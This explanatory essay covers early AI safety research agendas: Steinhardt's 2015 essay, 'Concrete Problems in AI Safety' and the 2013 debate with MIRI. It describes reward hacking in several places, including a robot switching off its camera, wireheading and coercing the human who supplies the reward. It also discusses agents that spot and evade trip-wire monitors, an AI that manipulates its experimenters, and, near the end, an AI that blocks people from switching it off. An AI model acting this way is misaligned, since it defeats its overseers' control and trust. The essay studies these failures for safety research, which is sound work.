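# Grounding long-term AI safety in present-day machine learning problems: Steinhardt's 2015 essay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

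## Why study long-term AI risk through the systems of today?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious unintended harm. In 2015 and 2016, a group of machine learning researchers proposed studying long-term risks through failures that anyone could already produce and measure in existing systems, expecting the lessons to carry over to far more capable ones. Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford University, argued for this approach in his June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Steinhardt wrote with five others, turned the approach into a list of research problems.

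### Models, objectives and rewards

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing all its rules by hand. The programmer supplies a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then changes the parameters until the model scores well on the objective function, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of an interview with Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper, gives examples. The objective for a speech recogniser is the share of words it gets right, and for a program that plays the board game Go it is the chance of winning.

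In supervised learning, the training examples come with the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that get more of it. Robots and self-driving cars are typical applications.

A model is trained on one set of data and then used on another. Most theory assumes that both sets come from the same source, but Daumé and Marcu (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers*, point out that this is often false. In their example, the word "monitor" is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* but most likely a noun in technical documentation, so a program that learned grammar from the newspaper will make mistakes on the documentation. Researchers call such a difference between the two sets of data distributional shift.

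### The debate in 2014 and 2015

Much of the public discussion of AI risk at the time concerned future machines. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much more capable than people would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was working on the mathematics of highly reliable reasoning. Many AI researchers thought these concerns were remote. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum (2016) lists biased software and injuries from self-driving cars among the nearer problems, and quotes Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called superintelligence a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

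An open letter of January 2015 briefly brought the camps together. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counts more than 70 scientists among the first signatories, and thousands of people signed later. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes leading machine learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, as well as Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Steinhardt also signed. The signatories agreed only that research on making AI robust and beneficial was timely and that some of it could start at once.

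Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) went further in the document behind the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which set out a short-term and a long-term agenda. They organized the technical part of each under the same four headings: verification, validity, security and control. They defended the long-term agenda by analogy with home insurance. People insure their homes without believing that they will probably burn down, and a non-negligible chance that AI will come to surpass people at most cognitive tasks is likewise enough to justify a modest investment in research.

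### Does AI deserve the care we give to bridges?

Steinhardt, writing for other researchers, asked whether AI merits the same engineering care as other technologies, such as bridges, and whether it merits precautions beyond that. He answered yes to the first question, even in the short term, and "likely also yes" to the second, in the long term. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity on balance. He granted that the usual objection, that it was too early to have this discussion, was reasonable in the abstract. But he replied that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arrive in the medium term, and that much of the work to address them would make existing systems more usable anyway.

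Steinhardt said that machine learning researchers wrote good software but lacked a mature method for engineering the statistical models that training produces. He found four faults in those models.

Today's systems are opaque. Engineers have no readable explanation of how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters (small by later standards) reaches a prediction, so they go through its mistakes and look for the input variables that did most to cause each one. This is laborious even for a narrow system.

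Machine learning systems are also monolithic, with no parts that an engineer could repair or replace separately. Splitting a system into a chain of smaller models can make this worse, because training fits each model to the particular inputs it receives, so changing one model disrupts the models after it.

Today's machine learning systems are fragile. Steinhardt cites Daumé and Marcu's finding that a classifier for named entities in text, such as people and places, had 92% accuracy on one dataset but 58% on another that looked much the same. Its error rate rose fivefold, though nobody had attacked or altered the program.

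Steinhardt also described these systems as poorly understood, meaning that engineers cannot predict how a model will behave in a new situation and so cannot tell in advance where it will work. This differs from opacity, which concerns the model's current inner workings. Theory covers the case where new data resemble the old, plus a few extensions, but offers very little else of practical use.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still accept all of this. Steinhardt expected few of his colleagues to dispute the list, but he complained that researchers were putting very little effort into fixing models compared with extending what they could do.

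### Does it need more than that?

For extra precautions he set a higher bar. A system that harms a few people creates a legal liability, he wrote, and only damage on a global scale would justify a major effort. He described five routes to it:

- Cyber-attacks. A small group with AI tools could take over internet-connected devices, cars included, and use them as weapons. AI needs no special raw material, so controlling its spread would be very difficult.
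- Autonomous weapons. Small, cheap drones are hard to detect or defend against, and they could also malfunction.
- Mis-optimisation. A highly capable AI could acquire a great deal of power and use it in pursuit of too narrow a goal.
- Unemployment. Automation could outrun any policy for dealing with it, and the shock could destabilise societies.
- Opaque systems. People could hand markets, and eventually functions of government, to systems they can no longer understand or correct. He saw an early case in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices.

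Steinhardt called each of these risks unlikely but not implausible, and argued that together they might still add up to a large one. Better-engineered models would mainly help with mis-optimisation, malfunctions and opacity. Cyber-attacks and drone warfare mostly involve people who intend harm, and mass unemployment could follow from systems that work perfectly.

Steinhardt then gave four reasons why controlling AI may be harder than controlling other things people build. An AI that acts as an agent has many more possible behaviours, so intuition is a poor guide to how it will pursue a goal. Its abilities may change quickly as it learns, which rules out the usual trial and error. It will also work in an open-ended domain. A bridge has a small number of jobs, chiefly to stay standing, and properties like tensile strength capture most of what matters, but nobody has a comparable short list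 for a general-purpose AI. The fourth reason, which matters most for the strategy, is that machine learning systems acquire knowledge much more easily than values.

A system that has learned a false fact will sooner or later make a wrong prediction, and further training can use that error to correct it. A wrong goal produces no such error. Suppose a news site trains a system to maximise clicks when its owners wanted well-informed readers. The system predicts clicks correctly, and nothing in the traffic data is evidence that clicks were the wrong goal. More data will make the system better at getting clicks without improving its goal.

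In 2015 this was true of common practice, since models learned about the world from data while programmers wrote the goals by hand. Steinhardt noted an exception, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences by observing what they do. But he also claimed that the asymmetry is fundamental, not just a feature of current methods. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gave a philosophical version of this claim, arguing from David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not.

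Steinhardt wrote that reality informs values "only weakly", but people do give a system some evidence about what they want when they complain, correct it or switch it off. That evidence takes effort to gather, and people are often wrong about their own values. A system can test its factual beliefs against the world without help, but someone has to supply the test of its goals. If that is right, this difference applies to a click-maximiser as much as to a superintelligence, and it is the best reason in the essay for thinking that research on one could teach us about the other.

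### Five directions for research

Steinhardt named five kinds of work that he thought researchers could make progress on right away. He expected many of them to have short-term benefits but said little about what those benefits would be.

Value learning means having a system learn what people want instead of writing its goals by hand. It is the most direct way to address mis-optimisation, and it would help today wherever a hand-written objective leads to unwanted behaviour. Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again.

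Weakly supervised learning, or learning from indirect or incomplete evidence instead of correct answers, addresses the same long-term worry. Nobody can provide reliably correct answers about human values, because people misjudge what they value, act immorally and change over time. A system that naively copied their behavior would copy all of this too. Steinhardt wanted guarantees that a learner can recover a quantity it observes only indirectly, under well-understood assumptions. In the short term, weakly supervised learning is attractive because labelling data by hand is expensive. Daumé and Marcu put the spending on annotated language resources in the millions of dollars, mostly for news text.

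In formal specification and verification, engineers state exactly what a system must do and then prove that it does so. This approach addresses the open-ended domain, where no short list of properties guarantees safety. Engineers had already verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, this way, and similar guarantees would be useful in a self-driving car. Writing the specification is harder than proving that a system meets it. Steinhardt did not know what formal language could even express the requirement that a speech transcriber do its job well. Russell and colleagues add that no proof can show that a specification is the right one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

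Transparency addresses the long-term worry about opaque systems in markets and government, and in the short term it would save engineers much of the work of searching through errors. Steinhardt thought it should be relatively easy to ensure that an AI has a good influence if its decision-making is transparent, but he did not argue for this large claim.

Strategic assessment differs from the other areas because much of it is not machine learning. It includes forecasting job losses, studying how attackers might use AI, looking for risks that nobody has identified, and thought experiments about advanced systems. It covers the ways AI could lead to catastrophe that better models would not prevent. Some of this work is also useful today, since a government could use a decent unemployment forecast regardless of its views on superintelligence.

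### The case as its authors put it in 2016

Steinhardt worked back from catastrophe to research that a laboratory could begin. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues said little about catastrophe and started from laboratory research on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Their five problems were negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. They argued in the introduction that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can lead to speculation without precision. Olah (2016) took the same position in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, and described the problems as minor today but important for future systems.

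"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still had a long-term purpose. Towards its end, the paper contrasts its approach with MIRI's more philosophical work and calls the empirical study of practical problems "robustly useful" against both short- and long-term risks. It also credits Steinhardt's essay as an inspiration. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said more directly that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom describes. He called his difference with people who worked on those scenarios directly "more tactical". He and Steinhardt had already discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders, in a conversation recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Amodei valued the "empirical feedback loop" of suspecting a fault, testing for it, finding that the system has one part of the problem but lacks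 another, and trying again.

Put together, the texts of 2015 and 2016 give an argument with four premises:

1. Shared causes: some failures of future, highly capable systems will have the same causes as failures of present ones.
2. Testability: researchers can produce the present failures, measure them and try out remedies.
3. Recruitment: problems of this kind will attract machine learning researchers whom talk of superintelligence puts off.
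4. Insurance: the work pays off even if the long-term worry is mistaken.

Therefore, the argument runs, studying present failures is a good way to reduce long-term risk, and people should start now.

The easiest premise to grant is that this research would be useful even if the long-term risks never materialised. Companies that sell speech recognisers, for example, already want them to cope with accents. Amodei and colleagues add that even small accidents could cause a justified loss of public trust in automated systems.

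Early evidence that this approach helped recruit researchers was anecdotal. Amodei reported that Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries, had called Amodei and his co-authors "the right people asking the right questions", and that researchers had been approaching Amodei about the topics since he joined OpenAI. He was describing the reception of his own paper, about ten weeks after it appeared. Others came to share the premise, including the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote that he would try to win the community over with "interesting problems" rather than philosophical arguments about alignment.

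Some long-term risks are harder to test on present-day systems than they may seem. The drop from 92% to 58% is easy to reproduce, but Amodei and colleagues concede that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously, and that side effects are much more likely in complex environments. They suggest this may explain why so few people had studied these problems. It also means that the systems of 2016 may have been too weak to show some of the failures that mattered.

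The argument depends mostly on the premise that present and future failures have shared causes. Without it, the other three premises justify the research only as good engineering. A cleaning robot that breaks fewer vases is worth having, but it reduces long-term risk only if a far more capable system would fail for the same reason and something like the same remedy would still work on it. Steinhardt's essay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" support the first condition, mainly through the asymmetry between knowledge and values, but give much less support for the second. In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) still described his task as trying to draw a line from failures in current systems to the ones people fear in future systems.

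Steinhardt's essay gives a reason to doubt that lessons from today's systems will always apply to later ones. If an AI's capabilities can change too fast for trial and error, the feedback loop that Amodei valued may be missing when it is most needed, and a remedy that passed every test on weak systems could first fail on one powerful enough to do serious damage.

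## What are the five concrete problems, and how could each be tested?

A feedback loop needs experiments, and Amodei and colleagues suggested at least one for each of their five problems. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong:

- The designer wrote down the wrong objective. This covers negative side effects and reward hacking.
- The designer knows the right objective, or has some way of checking it, but cannot afford to check often. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
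- The objective is right, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from the wrong data. This covers safe exploration and distributional shift.

One way to tell a wrong objective from mistaken beliefs is to ask whether unlimited data would fix the problem. A system with the right objective would behave properly once its beliefs were correct, but one with the wrong objective would still do harm after perfect learning because, as Steinhardt argued in 2015, data correct beliefs more readily than goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office using ordinary tools.

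### Negative side effects

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Going around the vase takes time, while breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, which depends only on the box. So the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

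Amodei and colleagues thought a general remedy might exist because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Unplanned changes also tend to be bad, since people have already arranged the office more or less as they like it.

Their first proposal is an impact regulariser, a term in the objective that penalises change to the environment. Call the state of the office at the start s₀ and its present state sᵢ. The simplest version gives the robot

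task reward − β × d(sᵢ, s₀),

where d measures the distance between the two states and β sets the price of change. If β is high enough, going round the vase pays better than breaking it.

The distance d counts every change, whoever causes it. When a worker puts a coffee cup on a desk, d grows, and the robot can improve its score by removing the cup or by keeping the worker away from the desk. Amodei and colleagues predicted that such an agent would resist all change, including the actions of other agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later produced this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, 2018).

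A better version compares the office with how it would look if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. The worker's cup would be on the desk either way, so only the broken vase counts as a change caused by the robot. But "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it is inefficient. They also warn that the result depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

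"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising influence. The robot should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never spills any. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future state of the world. Roughly, it measures, in bits, how much the agent's choices can determine what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had a key.

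But empowerment measures how precisely the agent controls events, not how much they matter. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because the agent has only two options, to press it or not (log₂ 2 = 1). If someone in the room writes down everything the robot does, empowerment reaches its maximum, though the notes may affect nobody. A penalty on empowerment could lead the robot to smash the vase now, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

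To test a regulariser, Amodei and colleagues propose a toy environment in which an agent moves a block among vases that do not affect its reward. The layout changes randomly every episode so that the agent cannot memorise it. The regulariser works if the agent learns to avoid the vases. A regulariser that passes this test might still work for little besides vases, and they wanted it eventually to transfer to entirely new applications.

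### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the robot collects the reward without doing the job, whereas the robot that broke the vase did move the box. Nothing in the robot's training marks this as cheating. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. One rewarded for every mess it cleans up can make more messes, like the textbook vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt.

This had already happened with simple systems. In one case that Amodei and colleagues cite, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, and it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. It is tempting to put each such case down to a careless designer. The paper argues instead that they have general causes, and names six:

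- Partially observed goals. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can only measure what its sensors detect.
- Complicated systems. As with any software, more complexity makes an exploitable bug more likely.
- Abstract rewards. A concept like "tidy" may need a learned model to recognise it, and some unusual inputs can fool such a model into giving a very high score.
- Goodhart's law. A measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.
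- Feedback loops. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks, and a brief burst of popularity can turn into permanent dominance.
- Environmental embedding. Something physical, such as a sensor or a chip, has to compute the reward, and an agent may be able to tamper with it.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. In the office, a designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The designer saw the correlation while the robot was cleaning, but the new reward encourages it to use bleach in ways that have little to do with cleanliness.

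Better measures help against Goodhart's law, but they do not prevent tampering. Even a perfect formula for cleanliness has to run on hardware, and an agent that can alter that hardware can give itself any score. Researchers call this wireheading. Amodei and colleagues considered it particularly hard to avoid, and most worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent could gain by coercing or harming that person.

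"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten partial remedies for reward hacking. One is to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the robot rates highly but a human would rate low. This works only if the reward agent is, in some sense, more powerful than the robot. Capping the reward removes the incentive to seek rare, enormous rewards, but a robot that turns off its camera still collects the ordinary reward for a clean room. Combining several rewards makes cheating harder, unless the same trick works on all of them.

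Another safeguard is the trip wire. The designer deliberately leaves a plausible weakness in the system, such as a score the robot could easily overwrite, and monitors it. If the robot exploits the weakness, the monitor stops it and alerts the designer. A trip wire detects reward hacking but does not fix its cause. A sufficiently capable agent might also recognise the trap and exploit a less obvious weakness instead, so an untouched trip wire is weaker evidence against reward hacking when the agent is more capable.

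The suggested experiment for reward hacking builds on the "delusion box", a simulated device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. Amodei and colleagues wanted environments where this possibility arises naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light near it. The experimenter keeps a separate record of what happens in the simulated world. If the agent's reward rises while the real task goes undone, the agent is hacking its reward. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) also separated reward from performance in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a set of small test worlds that each have a performance score hidden from the agent.

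### Scalable oversight

The robot's owner could judge its work well by spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Relying on these checks makes the first two problems worse, because a quick look might miss the broken vase or the mess under the rug that a thorough inspection would find.

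The robot also has to decide what to throw away. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said nobody would sell a robot that asked everyone in the building about every object. It has to learn from a few answers that sweet wrappers are rubbish and phones are not. It also has to handle subtle cases, such as throwing away a ticket for yesterday's concert but keeping one for tomorrow's.

The main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes, but the designer still judges it on all of them. The agent uses the episodes where it sees the reward to train a second model that predicts the reward in the rest, and it gives less weight to uncertain predictions. The cleaning robot might first learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts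 the answer. In the active version, the robot also chooses which episodes a person checks.

A predicted reward is another imperfect measure, so an agent that optimises it hard enough may exploit its errors. Occasionally checking the true reward limits this, because a mess hidden under the rug would lower the true score and show that the prediction was wrong. This protection fails if that check is wrong too. The method assumes that the owner can recognise good work given enough time, so it does not help with tasks that people cannot judge even after hours of inspection.

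Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. An agent that ignored the other 90% would need about ten times as many episodes to see the same number of rewards. The experiment would test whether a better method can learn nearly as fast as if every reward were visible. They expected success because the reward is very simple. The next step would be Atari games, where an agent might ask how many points it got when a particular enemy ship blew up and work out the rest of its score from the screen. Leike and colleagues left scalable oversight out of their test worlds because it was harder to specify in that form.

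### Safe exploration

A learning robot sometimes has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, or it will never find better ones. A bad experiment in a video game only loses some points, but one in an office could be dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

Common exploration methods don't account for this danger. One takes a random action every so often, and another treats untried actions as good until experience shows otherwise. A little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid the danger. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer.

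Engineers usually deal with the problem by programming the robot to avoid known disasters. For instance, they can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

A more general approach is bounded exploration, in which the robot experiments freely inside a region where it can recover from even the worst action. A drone high above the ground has time to recover from a mistake, and a cleaning robot might practise in an empty room with no sockets. If the robot has a model of its surroundings, it can predict whether an action would take it outside the safe region. It can also do most of its exploring in simulation and act more cautiously in the real office.

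Both methods need someone to know about the danger in advance. People must know that the region is safe, and the robot can't learn about electricity from a simulator that has no live sockets. The robot could ask a person before doing anything risky, but it may need to ask too often or act before anyone can answer, which is the oversight problem again.

The paper proposes testing agents in a suite of toy environments full of traps that are regular enough for a clever agent to predict. The traps should differ in kind, so that an agent cannot succeed by learning the quirks of one environment. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the company's announcement of the paper, gives the simpler example of whether an agent can learn to navigate without ever falling off a ledge. This is hard because falls during training also count.

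### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean in factories may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. Worse, it may do so with high confidence. Some of the paper's authors had seen speech recognisers fail on noisy recordings while still assigning high confidence to their answers. Amodei told Conn's listeners about a more offensive failure, in which Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He said one cause was that much of the training data showed white people. The software should have detected that the photos differed from its training data.

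Amodei and colleagues want a model to often do well on new data and to detect when it is doing badly, so that it can ask for help or act cautiously.

Importance weighting, an established statistical method, addresses the first. Suppose the inputs x, such as scenes the robot sees, follow a distribution p₀ in training and p∗ in use. The method weights each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x), so scenes that are more common in use than in training count for more. Averaging over the training data multiplies each scene's error by p₀(x), which cancels the p₀(x) in the weight and leaves the average error under p∗.

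Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot gets most of its training in offices, but its buyers use it mostly in factories:

| | Share of training data | Share of use | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 5% |
| Factory | 10% | 90% | 9 | 40% |

- Error measured on data like the training data: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%
- Error in use: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%
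- Weighted error on the training data: 0.9 × 1/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9 × 40% = 36.5%

The ordinary test makes the robot look more than four times as reliable as it is. The weighted test gives the right figure without any labelled examples from the buyers' factories, but it requires knowing how common each setting is in use.

Weighting makes the estimate much noisier, because the 100 factory examples out of 1,000 training examples carry 90% of the weight. Statisticians describe this loss of precision through the effective sample size, which falls as the mean squared weight rises. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also uses this relation. Here the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² ≈ 8.11, so the 1,000 examples carry about as much information as 1,000/8.11 ≈ 123 unweighted ones.

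The loss compounds for systems that act over many steps. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that if the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a sequence grows exponentially with its length. If each cleaning job covered two rooms drawn independently in the proportions above, the mean squared weight would be 8.11² ≈ 66, and 1,000 jobs would give an effective sample size of about 15.

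The method fails if there is no factory data, however much office data there is, because the factory weight becomes 0.9 divided by zero.

Real inputs also differ in more ways than the type of building. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a feature irrelevant to the answer can still change the weights and add noise. For the robot, wall colour could be such a feature.

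Importance weighting also depends on the covariate shift assumption, p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x). Scenes may become more or less common, but the right answer for a given scene must stay the same. Suppose the puddles in the training factories were water, but the puddles in the buyers' factories are acid that looks identical. The 40% error rate would no longer apply, and the weighted estimate would be wrong without any sign of the error. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable, because checking it would require the right answers for scenes encountered in use, which nobody has.

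This is why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses estimating a model's error on new data without labels. Such an estimate can be useful even when the model can't make good predictions, since it only has to show that the error is large. It requires its own assumptions, such as that certain kinds of error are independent of one another.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests building a speech recogniser that reliably estimates its own uncertainty. Researchers would train it on a standard dataset and test it on noisy and accented speech. It may get many words wrong, but its confidence should match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the words it assigns 70% confidence are correct. It should also perform no worse on the original data.

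### What the paper left to others

The paper deals only with accidents. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that other researchers were working on. They use "security" to mean attacks on a legitimate system, such as fooling a face recogniser, and "abuse" to mean attacks that use an AI system, such as training a program to break into websites. Transparency had been one of Steinhardt's five directions a year earlier.

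Under the paper's definition, a robot that does exactly what its owner intended has not had an accident, even if the owner intended it to spy on the staff. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to using the designer's intentions as the standard, because a system can serve its owner well while harming other people. Most of the original paper's omissions were deliberate, but this objection applies to its definition of an accident.

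Amodei described the work to Conn's listeners as "more kind of an agenda paper", with experiments to follow. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, importance weighting was standard statistics, and training on several kinds of data had helped one author's speech recognisers. The paper describes its remedies for side effects, reward hacking and, to a lesser extent, scalable oversight as preliminary ideas. It reports no results for impact regularisers, empowerment penalties or trip wires. Yet Amodei singled out side effects and reward hacking when he connected the five problems to the fears of people like Bostrom.

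## Why did agent-foundations researchers want to start elsewhere?

MIRI's researchers said they doubted that tests on present-day systems could show much about far more capable ones before either Steinhardt's essay or "Concrete Problems" appeared. In October 2013, Steinhardt and Amodei debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting. He admitted that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

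### An AI that makes people smile

In the transcript that Open Philanthropy posted, Yudkowsky describes an AI that aims to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can only get a smile by making somebody happy. It does so 10,000 times in a row, and its programmers conclude that they have built a machine that makes people happy. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, and it covers everything with them. Its goal hasn't changed, but it no longer needs to make people happy to achieve it.

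Yudkowsky accepted statistical arguments when their assumptions hold. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and every draw is independent and from the same barrel, he would trust the next draw to fail less than one time in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But 10,000 simulations followed by one run in the real world are not draws from the same barrel. This is distributional shift again, but caused by the growth of the system's own abilities. Importance weighting would not help, because nobody can collect data from the new setting beforehand.

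Amodei and Steinhardt thought the example was far-fetched. To get smiles out of people, the AI would need a detailed model of what makes them smile, and they found it odd that an AI with such a model would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would break down long before it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between happiness and a smiling face perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. He said that "reality bites back" when beliefs are wrong, but not when goals are. Steinhardt asked why values should be so different from beliefs, though two years later he made that difference a main argument of his own essay.

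Amodei's better reply was that safety and competence may be correlated, in which case many of the AIs that could end the world would first make some mistake that stops them from working. Yudkowsky accepted the correlation, since an AI has to work in order to be safe, but said that an AI can also work without being safe.

That is true, but it doesn't refute Amodei's point about how often dangerous systems would fail early, because a correlation can be strong and useful even if it has exceptions. Nobody in the room had data on this. Yudkowsky said he would have been much more optimistic if AI disasters were going to grow gradually in size, so that people could plot them on a chart leading up to the one that mattered. But he expected a self-improving AI to become superintelligent too suddenly for that.

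### Build the safety in, or wait for better tools?

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought developers would have to design an AI for safety from the ground up, much as engineers do with autopilots. Yudkowsky had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless project 30 years later would make its AI safe. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety. In his view, building it in from the start would take the least research but would require persuading developers to do it.

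Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard, and for that reason wanted to leave much of it until later, when researchers could experiment on an actual AI in a laboratory. He thought their chances without one were basically zero. Yudkowsky objected that a capable AI with the wrong goal has a reason to manipulate the people experimenting on it. Keeping humans in the loop was not yet a plan, because nobody had explained how the humans would avoid being fooled.

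Amodei eventually suggested that the disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how well people could see what an AI is doing and why. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" nevertheless left transparency to others, which is a little surprising.

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Steinhardt said he expected commercial developers to look for ways to have systems learn goals as those goals became harder to write by hand. He didn't know of anyone working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky believed that would still be true in 30 years. Companies started training their main products on people's judgements of which answers were better less than ten years later. But Yudkowsky had also said that commercial methods would stay well below human levels of abstraction,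 and that learning goals in this way would not be enough.

Towards the end, Yudkowsky offered a sample problem, which was to describe an AI that doesn't try to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that halts whenever a certain input changes to 1. Yudkowsky said this missed the difficulty. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible will get a taller stack if it keeps running, so it has a reason to block anyone who reaches for the off button. Steinhardt agreed that the problem was real but thought it was too early to work on it, since it depended on several others. He would start with an obstacle that had fewer prerequisites. Yudkowsky called that reasonable and said he had chosen the switch-off problem the same way.

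### What MIRI proposed to study

A year later MIRI published its own list in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The largest part was on what Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design. They named four topics and asked what an ideal reasoner would do, leaving aside for the moment how to build one.

**Realistic world-models.** The standard theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, describes a predictor that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This predictor is outside the world it observes, but a real AI runs on a machine inside the world, and nobody had a theory for that case. Defining the AI's goal is a related problem. If the designer defines it in terms of what the AI observes, a capable AI will take control of its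 own sensors. Defining it in terms of the world, say as an amount of diamond, requires the AI to find diamond in its own model of physics, which may not contain atoms as the designer conceived of them.

**Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of its options. But a deterministic program will take only one of them, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. Suppose a program plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A program that uses ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so it defects, because defecting scores higher whichever move the copy makes (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But the copy makes the same move, so each gets 1, when each would have gotten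 3 if the program cooperated.

A box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone who has the machine's full blueprint but can't work out which chute the ball will come out of faces **logical uncertainty**. Standard probability theory covers uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

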